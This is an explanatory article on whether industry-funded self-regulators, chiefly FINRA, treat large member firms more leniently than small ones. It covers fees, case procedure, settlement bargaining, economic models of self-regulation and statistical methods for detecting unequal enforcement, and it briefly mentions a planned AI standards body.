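# Do industry-funded self-regulators discipline large members as strictly as small ones?

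## What is an industry-funded self-regulator, and how does it punish its members?

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for the firms in an industry, punishes those that break them, and is funded by their fees. The largest members usually pay the most, which raises the question of whether they are punished less strictly than small members for comparable violations. This question became pressing in September 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI standards body modelled on the SRO for US brokerage firms (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

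That SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). FINRA publishes enough about its fees and procedures for an outsider to trace its funding and its cases in some detail.

### Three kinds of self-regulator

SROs differ in how they can enforce their rules. A purely voluntary SRO can enforce them only to the extent that members value belonging. New York's brokers organised their stock exchange as a voluntary body in 1792, after a scandal in the government bond market. *Is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority a Government Agency?* (2007), by Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former securities regulator, explains that such bodies fixed commissions, which gave members who wanted a share a reason to stay and follow the rules. A member can leave if the punishment would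 be worse than losing its membership. The same would be true of the AI body described in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which is planned without government oversight.

A statute can make an industry's own rules binding on everyone in it. In 1934 President Roosevelt approved a code that the securities industry had drafted under the National Industrial Recovery Act, which made it binding on brokers who traded outside the exchanges. The Supreme Court soon struck down the act, and the code lost its legal force (Peirce 2015, *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*).

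In the remaining kind, a government agency supervises the SRO and can block its rules, hear appeals against its penalties and discipline the SRO itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA in this way.

### Legal basis, membership and board

The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the SEC. An association's rules had to ensure, among other things, "fair representation of its members", an "equitable allocation of dues" and appropriate discipline. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered a year later and had no competitors. It became FINRA in 2007, when it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

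Membership was optional at first. From 1964 the SEC could regulate non-members directly, and it was supervising about 600 of them when Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. As a result, even FINRA's biggest payers cannot take their fees elsewhere over a penalty they dislike unless they leave the brokerage business.

The SEC gained more control over SROs during the same period. Since 1975, SROs have needed its approval for their rules, and it can amend those rules on its own initiative. It also examines FINRA's budget, governance, pay and regulatory work. In 1996, it censured the NASD for failing to enforce its rules against dealers on Nasdaq, the electronic stock market that the NASD then owned. The dealers had coordinated prices and harassed competitors who refused to go along, and the SEC found that they had exercised "undue influence" over the NASD's regulatory affairs. This is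 a documented case of capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. However, the finding concerned the dealers as a group, so it does not establish that large dealers fared better than small ones.

In the 1996 settlement, the NASD agreed to give public members a larger role on its board and to have professional staff chair its disciplinary hearings. FINRA's board still includes both representatives of member firms and public representatives, and it approves the budget and all major financial decisions. The law requires that members have fair representation in choosing directors, and that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The SEC has pushed for more independent directors but does not choose them, whereas it appoints the board members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors.

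Accounts differ on how much control this leaves the industry. Karmel treats FINRA as a private body because the industry, not the SEC, controls its governance and the selection of its board. Peirce argues that FINRA is no longer a self-regulator in any real sense and is not properly accountable to its members or the public. If she is right, large firms have weaker formal means of influencing discipline than the word "self-regulation" suggests, and any leniency towards them would have to come from something other than formal control.

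### Who pays

FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 was $1,663 million after rebates. Regulatory fees on member firms supplied 60 per cent of it. Charges for services such as registrations, qualification exams and arbitration supplied 23 per cent. The other 17 per cent came from contract work, mainly for exchanges and for a market-wide database of trades.

The regulatory fees follow a firm's revenue, its headcount and its trading. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts the 2025 yield of the revenue fee at $524.6 million and of the headcount fee at $123.0 million. Many firms pass the trading fee on to their customers. The revenue fee works like an income tax with brackets, except that the rates do not climb steadily. They peak on revenue between $25 million and $50 million, drop sharply, and rise again above $25 billion. At the rates in force through 2025, which appear in the SEC's *Notice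 of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024), firms with steady revenue would owe these amounts:

| Annual gross revenue | Revenue fee | Fee as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,200 | 0.12% |
| $25 million | $42,768 | 0.17% |
| $50 million | $135,393 | 0.27% |
| $100 million | $172,293 | 0.17% |
| $5 billion | $2,720,293 | 0.05% |
| $30 billion | $20,135,293 | 0.07% |

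The largest firms therefore pay far more in dollars but a smaller share of what they earn. Rates are rising in steps until 2028, when the $30 billion firm will owe about $26.5 million, while the smallest firms will still pay a flat $1,200. The headcount fee per person also falls as a firm grows. The biggest bill, $20 million, is a little over one per cent of FINRA's operating revenue. FINRA's budget therefore doesn't depend on any one firm's revenue fee, although several of the largest firms acting together would have more influence.

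FINRA budgets on the assumption that it will collect no fines, and it does not base staff pay on them. The board or its finance committee must separately approve each use of fine money, for one of four purposes: one-off projects that improve oversight or compliance, education and training, projects required by new legal, regulatory or audit rules, and topping up depleted reserves. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it imposed $74.2 million in fines that year and had $84.9 million of qualifying spending, so reserves and operating surplus covered the difference. Some of the spending pays for services to members, including $9.0 million for conferences, a support centre and other compliance help. Keeping fines separate removes much of the incentive to fine firms for revenue, but it does not address the incentive to be lenient with firms that pay large fees.

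### The path of a case

FINRA might learn that a firm's brokers have been overcharging customers on bond trades from automated surveillance, an examination, the firm's own filings, a customer complaint, an anonymous tip or another regulator. FINRA's *Enforcement* page outlines the process from there. In 2025 FINRA conducted 970 risk-based examinations of member firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for cause. Staff begin to exercise discretion at this stage, when they decide which firms look risky, which alerts deserve a closer look and how far back to investigate.

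If an examiner does find the overcharging, staff can close the matter, send a private warning called a Cautionary Action Letter, hand the matter to another regulator or refer it to Enforcement, the department that brings charges. This may be the most important choice in the process. Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, reviewed the enforcement programme for FINRA (2026) and found that staff have often made consequential decisions by the time they refer a case, sometimes including whom to charge and on what theory. Enforcement typically does not start its own cases. Eckert and Paredes relied on dozens of meetings with staff, firms, lawyers and investor advocates and did not analyse case files, so their review shows at what stage staff make these decisions, but not whether they decide differently for large firms.

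After a referral, staff send the firm a letter, tell it which attorney is in charge and offer an introductory meeting. Towards the end of the inquiry, the firm can have another meeting, where staff describe their evidence and the firm can dispute it. The attorney then recommends no action, a Cautionary Action Letter or formal charges, and a committee of senior officials discusses novel or noteworthy matters. A Cautionary Action Letter names the rule the firm broke, but it does not count as formal discipline and does not appear on BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of firms and brokers. It may be enough if customers suffered no harm or have their money back, or if the firm cooperated well or fixed the problem unprompted. These criteria give staff considerable discretion. They may also help firms with big compliance departments, which can find and repay overcharged customers before anyone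 asks. This could create a size gap, meaning a difference in how large and small members fare for comparable violations, even without favouritism.

If FINRA staff want formal discipline, they first offer a settlement. The firm can negotiate the charges, the penalty and the wording. If the two sides agree, the firm signs a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent, which accepts the findings without admitting or denying them. Eckert and Paredes report that the overwhelming majority of disciplinary matters against firms are resolved through negotiation.

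A separate staff unit, the Office of Disciplinary Affairs, must approve each settlement. It checks the legal and evidentiary basis and compares the penalty with precedent and with FINRA's Sanction Guidelines. FINRA's rules assign this approval to the National Adjudicatory Council, an appeals body of up to fifteen people, most of them from outside the industry. The council delegated the job to the staff office many years ago and in practice gives no direct input on settlements. The reviewers want FINRA to reconsider that delegation. They also want FINRA's chief executive, who sits on the board alongside representatives of member firms, to take a larger part in individual cases before they are resolved. He has said that he will engage more directly in enforcement decisions. His involvement might make outcomes more consistent, but it would also add another point at which a senior official can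 exercise discretion.

A firm that refuses to settle normally gets a "Wells call", in which staff set out the proposed charges, and generally has 30 days to argue against them in writing. Staff can still drop or narrow the case. If they decide to proceed and the Office of Disciplinary Affairs agrees, they file a public complaint, and a hearing panel under FINRA's Office of Hearing Officers decides the case. People from member firms can serve as adjudicators in some cases. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, which can also review a panel's decision without an appeal, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals. Few firms take a case through every stage, and the cost of doing so is presumably harder to bear for a firm with ten brokers than for one with ten thousand.

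FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland that ThinkAdvisor (2026) published. That is small compared with the 6,500 examinations and investigations for cause, which suggests that most matters end in private. The comparison is rough because the larger figure includes work still open at the end of the year and leaves out matters that staff had already referred to Enforcement.

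### Sanctions and size classes

The mildest formal sanction is a censure, a public reprimand. FINRA can also fine a firm or a person, suspend either for a time, or exclude them from the industry by barring the person or expelling the firm. It can order them to pay restitution to customers, give up illicit profits, or repair the procedures that failed. The Sanction Guidelines recommend a range for each typical violation, with separate ranges of fines for firms of different sizes. Staff and hearing panels may go above or below the range when aggravating or mitigating facts call for it.

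FINRA's bans and suspensions fall almost entirely on individuals. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people and suspended 235, but it suspended only four firms and expelled one. For most firms, the practical questions are whether FINRA brings a formal case, how much money it demands, and whether it charges the firm, the broker or both.

FINRA classifies its members by their number of registered representatives, the people licensed to sell securities for them. A small firm has up to 150, a mid-size firm 151 to 499, and a large firm 500 or more. The fee increases FINRA proposed in 2024 came to about $4,135 a year for the average small firm, $82,500 for a mid-size one and $415,000 for a large one, according to The DI Wire's *FINRA seeks to raise financial member fees in 2025*. Because revenue doesn't affect the classification, a trading firm with a hundred representatives and billions of dollars in revenue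 would still be a small firm.

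## Why might a self-regulator go easier on its largest members, or harder?

FINRA had 141 large firms in 2024, 4.3 per cent of its membership, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Raise Fees Starting in 2025* (2024). FINRA might go easier on a large firm because a dispute with it could do FINRA more harm than a dispute with a ten-person brokerage, but it might also be stricter because a scandal at a large firm could be more damaging too.

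### Fees, exit, votes and collateral damage

When a few members supply much of an SRO's income, its managers have a reason not to antagonise them. Staff who sense this may look harder at other firms, or settle with the big payers on lenient terms, even if nobody tells them to. In an extreme case described in the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), one member of the National Stock Exchange, itself an SRO, paid about 47 per cent of the exchange's transaction charges in 2003. The SEC thought such dependence could lead SROs to enforce their rules less against large members than against small ones, although it called its evidence anecdotal. The effect should be weaker at FINRA, whose budget does not depend on any one firm's revenue fee.

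A large member may also be able to take its business elsewhere. An exchange that disciplines its busiest trader risks losing that trader's fees and volume to a rival, and the SEC reported concerns that exchanges were favouring key participants to keep them. US brokers cannot leave their self-regulator now that membership is compulsory, but they can still lobby over who regulates them. In the early 2000s about 180 firms answered to both the NASD and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Peirce recounts that when the SEC set out seven options for reform, the industry's main trade group backed putting all brokers under a single member regulator. The merger that created FINRA in 2007 moved in that direction. Organised members can evidently press for a different regulator, but that does not mean any large firm has used that threat to soften a case.

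Large members can influence discipline more directly through votes and committee seats. Before the reforms of 1996, they held a majority or a substantial share of the seats on the NASD's board. Nasdaq dealers were also heavily represented on the district committees that decided whether to start disciplinary proceedings, and these committees could stop a case before any hearing. FINRA's staff now decide whether to bring charges, so a large firm would have to exert its influence through the board, which controls the budget.

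A severe penalty can also harm bystanders. Expelling a brokerage with millions of customers could leave them unable to trade while their accounts moved elsewhere. Staff will therefore hesitate to threaten expulsion, and a firm that knows this can resist lesser penalties too. In Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), some industry experts similarly argue that investors are protected by the waivers that spare large firms from disqualification from certain kinds of financial business. This argument justifies keeping a firm open, but not reducing its fine or treating the employees responsible more gently.

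### Settling with a firm that can afford to fight

A large firm can pay to fight a disciplinary case for a long time, which affects what settlement the self-regulator's staff will accept to avoid that fight. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining since at least *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (1974), in which Landes examined why most criminal cases settle before trial.

Suppose a small firm and a large firm commit the same violation, and a hearing panel would fine either one $1 million if staff proved the case. The small firm would spend $100,000 on its defence. The large firm would spend $300,000 on specialist lawyers and expert witnesses, which would lower staff's chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent and double their hearing costs. Staff have a fixed budget, so they must pay for the hearing with money from other cases, where each $100,000 would have produced $150,000 in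 fines.

Staff will accept no less than the expected fine at a hearing minus the fines they would lose from other cases. The firm will pay no more than the expected fine plus its own legal costs.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine if staff win | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Staff's chance of winning | 80% | 50% |
| Expected fine at a hearing | $800,000 | $500,000 |
| Staff's spending on the hearing | $100,000 | $200,000 |
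| Fines lost in other cases | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Least that staff will accept | $650,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm's own legal costs | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Most that the firm will pay | $900,000 | $800,000 |
| Settlement halfway between | $775,000 | $500,000 |

The large firm pays about a third less for the same violation, although staff apply the same rule to both firms and favour neither. Staff's minimum is $450,000 lower for the large firm, $300,000 of it because of the poorer odds and $150,000 because of the other cases staff would have to drop.

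The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If the large firm's lawyers are already on salary and a hearing costs it nothing extra, it will pay at most $500,000 to settle, and the halfway settlement falls to $350,000. If a public hearing would cost it $200,000 in lost business on top of the original legal costs, the halfway settlement rises to $600,000. The fines in the example represent discipline in general, since FINRA does not rely on fines for income.

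Favouritism, by contrast, would mean that staff accepted less from the large firm even if the evidence, the odds and the costs were the same. The effect on customers may be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the example, a larger enforcement budget would narrow the difference in what staff are willing to accept, but replacing staff would not.

Economists studying government enforcement have reached contrasting results on how much a regulator's preferences explain unequal punishment. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) examined water pollution cases in California. They attribute most of the variation in punishment for apparently similar violations to differences in polluters' compliance costs, and less to the regulator's preferences. In *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct*, Chen, Jia and colleagues applied a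 similar method to the SEC's accounting cases. They estimate that variation in enforcement would fall by 75 per cent if the SEC had the same preferences towards every company.

That second estimate is not strong evidence of favouritism, because "preferences" in the study include the political difficulties and administrative costs that the SEC expects from pursuing a company. A company that is expensive to investigate would therefore look like one that the SEC prefers to spare. The sample also covers only the larger half of listed companies, so the result can't show whether the SEC treats them differently from small ones.

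### Publicity, deep pockets and shared reputation

A self-regulator might go harder on large members because a fine on a well-known firm reaches the newspapers, where compliance officers at other firms read about it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), who studied water pollution fines, reason that penalising one plant can show others that the regulator is willing to penalise them too. If more firms notice when the offender is famous, staff with a limited budget can deter more misconduct by pursuing large members. But attention does not guarantee a harsh result. Choi (2020), writing in the *Fordham Law Review*, lists media attention among the factors that may affect the SEC's choices, and also describes the SEC's 2011 case against Citigroup, in which the charges were lighter than some in the market had expected.

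Staff can also demand both a heavy fine and full repayment of customers from a large firm, because it may easily afford a fine that would close a small brokerage. Gadinis (2012), in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, notes that a firm's resources can add to what harmed investors receive. But a bigger fine isn't necessarily a stricter one. A $1 million fine is 4 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $25 million, and 0.02 per cent for one that takes in $5 billion.

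Other members may also have reason to want large offenders punished. Customers who hear of fraud at a leading brokerage may come to distrust all brokers, so honest firms that gained nothing from the fraud lose business too. Dealers who traded outside the exchanges faced this problem after the crash of 1929, and in 1933 they formed a committee to issue best practices and repair their collective image. Its voluntary successor attracted only about 1,700 of the country's 6,000 dealers, according to the SEC, which suggests that concern for their shared reputation was not enough to make most dealers accept common rules.

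Concern for the industry's reputation can also lead an SRO to prefer a private warning to a public case, particularly if the public doesn't yet know about the misconduct. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) cites work by the economist Javier Núñez showing that SROs have incentives to cover up violations they detect.

Finally, an SRO that is visibly lenient may lose its powers to the government. Members have reason to fear this, since the industry has generally preferred peer regulation as less invasive. Misconduct at a large firm harms more customers and is more likely to draw lawmakers' attention, so leniency toward large firms carries the greatest risk. The SEC's *Special Study* of 1961–1963 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members, and that their regulation falters without vigilant SEC oversight.

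### A model of self-regulation under threat

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) formally modeled the threat of government action in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*. In their model, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. Only the agent sees whether the result is high or low, so a dishonest agent can report a low result and keep the difference.

The SRO maximises the welfare of its members, the agents, while the government maximises the welfare of customers. The SRO moves first and decides how often to investigate and what penalties to impose. The government observes this and decides whether to add its own investigations. Customers then either offer agents a contract or take their money elsewhere.

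A customer can keep an agent honest in two ways: through the risk of a penalty, or through a success fee large enough to make lying unattractive. If *p* is the chance that someone investigates a low report, *g* is what the agent could gain by lying, and *u* is the value the agent places on money, the smallest sufficient fee *f* satisfies

u(f) = (1 − p) × u(g).

The right-hand side is an agent's expected payoff from lying, given that an agent who is caught loses everything. When investigations become rarer, *p* falls and the fee has to rise. Members of a lax SRO therefore earn more even if none of them cheats. They compete for customers, but the SRO's policy sets a minimum fee.

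Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assign numerical values to the model. In their main version, an investment returns 200 with 25 per cent probability and 20 otherwise, so *g* is 180. An investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40, and customers bear these costs. Customers' alternatives are worth between 5 and 105. The fees and participation rates below follow from these assumptions and apply before any government investigation.

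| SRO investigates | Success fee | Customers who take part | Members' payoff without government | Government's best response | Members' payoff after response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of low reports | 180 | 15% | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | Investigate another 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | Investigate none | 11 |

Left alone, the self-regulator chooses an investigation rate of 32 per cent. Not investigating at all would bring higher fees but too few customers, while investigating more would attract customers but reduce fees too much. Customers would be better off at a rate of 67 per cent, where their payoff is 13 instead of 7.

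The threat of government investigations leads the SRO to roughly double its own investigation rate, from 32 to 67 per cent. If it stayed at 32 per cent, the government would add its own, more expensive investigations. The success fee would then fall from 83 to about 23, but the share of customers who take part would rise only from 37 to about 42 per cent, because customers bear the cost of the extra investigations. Members would end up with 10. When the SRO investigates 67 per cent itself, the government makes no investigations and members get 11.

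Van Koten and Ortmann tested these predictions in a Prague laboratory with 168 people, who played the role of an SRO or the government for money. In the last rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random play. The participants could see the payoffs, so the experiment tested whether people respond to these incentives. It did not test whether real SROs have them.

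*The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), which presents an earlier version of the model, adds that an SRO will set lower penalties than customers want and will enforce more vigorously when customers have better alternatives. *Misselling through Agents*, which models how firms reward their sales agents, similarly concludes that self-regulation sets the standard for suitable sales too low.

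The government's threat works only if the government can see what the SRO is doing. Van Koten changed the model so that an SRO could announce strict enforcement and then not carry it out. Because the government can no longer trust the announcement, it investigates as though there were no SRO, and the SRO does nothing. In his experiments, 75 to 85 per cent of pairs reached this outcome in the last few rounds. He suggests that the government check whether the SRO keeps its promise. For FINRA, that would mean looking at private warnings and abandoned investigations as well as published penalties.

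None of this directly predicts that an SRO will treat large and small members differently. The agents in the model are identical, and the SRO gives each the same weight, so lax enforcement helps them all. Predicting a difference requires a further assumption, and its direction depends on which assumption is made. An SRO that gave more weight to members with more votes or larger fees might go easier on them. If the government intervened mainly after scandals at large firms, the SRO would have reason to concentrate on those firms and neglect small ones.

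### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these pressures can operate at once and offset one another, so equal average penalties would not rule any of them out. But they should leave different patterns. If career incentives matter, for example, leniency should vary with which staff member handled the case and where that person hoped to work next.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Dependence on fees | Leniency follows a firm's share of the SRO's income, whatever its headcount |
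| Exit and lobbying | Leniency is greater where members can leave, or while lawmakers are choosing a regulator |
| Votes and seats | Firms with people on the board or committees fare better than equally large firms without them |
| Capacity to litigate | Large firms settle for less and win more hearings, mainly in cases with room for argument |
| Collateral damage | Large firms avoid expulsion and suspension but still pay heavy fines |
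| Publicity | Staff bring more cases against well-known firms for comparable conduct |
| Ability to pay | Large firms pay more dollars per violation but face no more charges or suspensions |
| Shared reputation | The SRO punishes large firms for public scandals and handles hidden misconduct privately |
| Threat of takeover | Enforcement against large firms tightens after scandals and relaxes when political attention fades |

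Simple violations are the best way to distinguish favouritism from unequal resources. A firm either filed a report on time or it didn't, and expensive lawyers can do little to dispute that. If large firms were fined less than small ones for equally late reports, with similar records and harm, favouritism would be a more plausible explanation than better lawyers. A gap that appeared only in complicated cases, such as those about whether a firm adequately supervised its brokers, would fit the settlement example better.

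## How could anyone tell whether treatment is unequal?

FINRA filed 103 formal disciplinary actions against small firms in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). Executives of small firms have long suspected that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back. The increase is consistent with that suspicion, but also with small firms breaking more rules or examiners visiting more of them. Large firms make up only about 4 per cent of FINRA's members, so most cases would involve smaller firms even if FINRA treated all its members equally.

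### Choosing a denominator

A hypothetical self-regulator brings 90 actions a year against its small members and 30 against its large ones, and never brings more than one against the same firm.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,000 | 150 |
| Registered representatives | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| Actions | 90 | 30 |
| Actions per 100 firms | 3 | 20 |
| Actions per 10,000 representatives | 15 | 0.6 |
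| Actions per 100 violations, if each group committed 300 | 30 | 10 |

A large firm is almost seven times as likely as a small one to face a disciplinary action, but small firms face 25 times as many actions per representative. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures strictness. Dividing by headcount makes sense for offences that any broker can commit, such as overcharging a customer, but works poorly for duties that each firm has only once regardless of size, such as filing an annual report.

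Strictness depends on the share of violations that the self-regulator punishes, but nobody has counted the violations. If small and large firms each committed 300, the self-regulator punished 30 per cent of the violations at small firms and 10 per cent at large ones. If small firms committed 300 and large firms only 100, it was equally strict with both groups. If violations were proportional to headcount, large firms committed 2,500 and it punished 1.2 per cent of them. The 30 actions against large firms show only that those firms committed at least 30 violations, provided that none of the charges was mistaken.

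Fines raise the same difficulty. Suppose a small firm with $2 million in revenue pays $50,000, or 2.5 per cent of its revenue, and a large firm with $10 billion pays $1 million, or 0.01 per cent. The difference is much smaller per representative, at $2,500 for a small firm of average size and $300 for a large one. *Heterogeneous Enforcement*, a study of workplace safety fines, also measures fines per worker. Factories that paid more than $100 per worker became about 70 per cent more likely to close. This measure helps to show how much a fine hurts a firm, but a fine that hurts badly can still be small for the offence.

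Whether a fine deters a firm depends on what the firm stands to gain from the violation. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) uses the standard economic model, in which an offender goes ahead if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. At the punishment rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the expected fine is $15,000 for the small firm and $100,000 for the large one. If the small firm could gain $10,000 from the violation and the large firm $500,000, the fines would deter only the small firm.

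### Three steps to a sanction

For any one firm in a given year, the chance of a sanction is the product of three probabilities:

P(sanction) = P(violation) × P(detected | violation) × P(charged | detected).

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that staff bring a charge once they have found a violation. The formula assumes that every charge leads to a sanction and leaves out how severe the sanction is. Very different combinations of the three terms can produce the invented self-regulator's 30 actions against large firms:

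| | Violations | Detected | Charged, of those detected | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 300 | 60% (180) | 50% | 90 |
| Large firms, if they break fewer rules | 100 | 60% (60) | 50% | 30 |
| Large firms, if their violations are harder to find | 300 | 20% (60) | 50% | 30 |
| Large firms, if staff charge them less often | 300 | 60% (180) | 17% | 30 |
| Large firms, if they break more rules and staff find most violations but charge few | 600 | 80% (480) | 6% | 30 |

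If large firms break fewer rules, there is no gap in treatment. If their violations are harder to find, the remedy is better surveillance. Only the last two rows of the table involve lenient charges against large firms, and even that leniency might be due to the cost of litigating against them.

The terms also affect one another. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) models companies in which detection strength adjusts to the severity of fraud. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that strict and lax monitoring can catch the same number of offenders. For example, 1,000 firms might have possible gains from an offence that range evenly from nothing up to the amount of the fine. If the regulator catches 20 per cent of offenders, the offence is profitable for 800 firms, and the regulator catches 160. If it catches 80 per cent, the offence is profitable for only 200 firms, and it again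 catches 160. An inspector paid per catch will prefer lax monitoring, which takes less work. A fall in cases against large firms could therefore mean that the regulator has deterred them or that it has stopped looking for offences.

A count of detected cases that doesn't vary with firm size is no more reassuring. Wang (2005), in *Securities Fraud*, points out that the same characteristic can affect fraud and its detection in opposite ways, so that the number of detected cases doesn't show its effect. This could easily happen with size, if large firms broke more rules but hid their violations better.

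### Estimating violations that nobody caught

Economists have tried to separate the first two terms statistically. One approach is detection-controlled estimation (Feinstein, *Detection Controlled Estimation*, 1990). An early application, Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), used data from more than a thousand reactor inspections and allowed for violations that inspectors had missed.

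The workings are easiest to follow in a later study of tax audits, Feinstein's *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991). It has one equation for how much a taxpayer evades and another for what fraction of it the examiner finds. An audit that turns up nothing can mean that the taxpayer was honest or that the examiner missed the evasion, so the model adds the two probabilities:

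P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(missed | evasion).

The estimates are the values that make the actual audit results most likely. They require facts that belong in only one equation. For example, a taxpayer's occupation might affect evasion, while the examiner's identity should affect only detection. If two examiners handle similar returns and one finds twice as much evasion, that examiner is presumably better at finding it. Feinstein estimated that the average examiner found about half of all evasion. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did.

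The method assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none. It also estimates relative rates better than absolute ones. It can show which of two examiners is better at detecting evasion, but its estimate of how much they both miss depends on the mathematical form of the equations. If examiners catch 10 per cent of taxpayers evading, perhaps 20 per cent evade and examiners catch half of them, or perhaps 50 per cent evade and examiners catch a fifth. Feinstein gives an extreme case in which researchers can estimate only the product of the two base rates and, for a variable that appears in both equations, only its combined effect. Firm size is likely to be such a variable, because it may affect both how often firms break rules and how easily examiners notice.

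The tax results are mixed evidence for the method. Feinstein estimated that $83.7 billion in revenue was lost to evasion in 1987, very close to the tax authority's estimate of $84.9 billion, which used a different method. But his separate estimates for hidden income and false deductions suggested that examiners were worse at spotting false deductions, even though deductions leave a paper trail.

Later researchers have mostly used a related method, the bivariate probit model with partial observability. It gives each company two hidden scores, one for its tendency to cheat and one for its tendency to be caught, and the researcher sees only whether both are above a threshold. The econometrician Dale Poirier showed in 1980 that such data can be enough to estimate both scores, if certain variables affect only one of them. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting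 Misstatements* applies the model to three earlier studies of companies that had to correct their accounts, and *Illegal insider trading* applies it to trading on inside information.

Statisticians are less confident in these models. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, tested a version of the model on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. It did well when the data followed its assumptions and badly when the relationships were curved instead of straight. They prefer to state an assumed detection rate, divide the rate of caught cheating by it, and see how much the estimate changes with a different rate.

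They did this with 25,889 yearly records of US companies, of which the SEC had cited 0.5 per cent for accounting misconduct. Both of their main scenarios assumed that the SEC finds 30 per cent of misconduct on average. The first also assumed that a company's income had no effect on detection. In that scenario, the food company ConAgra, their illustration, had a higher estimated chance of cheating when its income was higher relative to its assets. The second assumed that high-income companies attracted more scrutiny, and the relationship reversed. The results of a study of brokerages could also reverse depending on how closely examiners are assumed to watch large firms.

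### What published cases leave out

Most research starts from published cases, which leave out those that staff dropped or settled privately. The SEC's files give an idea of how many cases this excludes. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2019) uses a list of 12,861 formal investigations closed since 2000, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. In an average year, 10 per cent of listed companies were under investigation, while enforcement actions typically concern less than 1 per cent. This overstates the gap, because the average investigation lasts three years and is counted in each of them. But there were still roughly 4.5 investigations per 100 companies per year, so most must have ended without a public case.

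The largest tenth of companies accounted for 20 per cent of those investigations and the smallest tenth for 6 per cent. The difference could reflect stricter scrutiny of large companies, or more misconduct at them. The SEC would not release the subject or the outcome of each investigation, so the data can't show whether it quietly closed more of the large-company cases.

FINRA keeps its investigations confidential too, and says on its enforcement page that a "significant number" of matters each year end without action. If staff use private warnings more freely for large firms, the published record can make those firms look harshly treated. Suppose the invented self-regulator detects 180 violations at large firms and 180 at small ones, with 30 serious and 150 minor in each group. It fines any firm $200,000 for a serious violation and $50,000 for a minor one. It charges every serious violation.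 It also charges 60 of the minor ones at small firms, but none at large firms, which get private warnings instead. The average published fine is then $200,000 for large firms and $100,000 for small ones, even though the large firms were treated more leniently.

A published charge may also be milder than the conduct behind it. ThinkAdvisor (2021) reported that about 95 per cent or more of FINRA's enforcement cases end in a settlement letter. If a large firm bargains an accusation of fraud down to one of poor supervision, a researcher will compare it with small firms that only supervised poorly. Their fines may match, and the researcher won't see the leniency. FINRA lets firms submit a statement of mitigating circumstances when they settle, but doesn't publish it, so an outsider can't easily check whether a light penalty was deserved.

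### Stronger designs

A researcher can reduce these problems by comparing cases in which firms of different sizes broke the same rule, did similar harm and had similar records. Gadinis compared SEC cases against large and small brokerages for the same violation and comparable harm. This answers the most basic objection, that the two groups did different things, but it leaves out cases that staff never brought. FINRA also gives priority to repeat violations that it previously handled informally, and because those records are private, two firms with clean public histories may look very different to its staff.

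Even a careful comparison can have several explanations. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) report that when the SEC charged the largest audit firms, it was less likely to impose harsher penalties on them, but they treat mild enforcement as only one possible explanation.

Randomly assigning cases to staff would help to separate the effect of the decision-maker from the effect of the case. Suppose two attorneys at the invented self-regulator are each randomly assigned 90 detected violations at small firms and 90 at large ones. Each charges 45 of the small-firm cases, but one charges 25 of the large-firm cases and the other only 5. Chance is unlikely to have given the second attorney so many weaker cases, so the difference probably comes from the attorneys. But the first attorney also charges large firms less often than small ones, and random assignment cannot show whether this is because of leniency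 or because large-firm cases are generally weaker. It would also fail to detect leniency towards large firms if all the staff were equally lenient.

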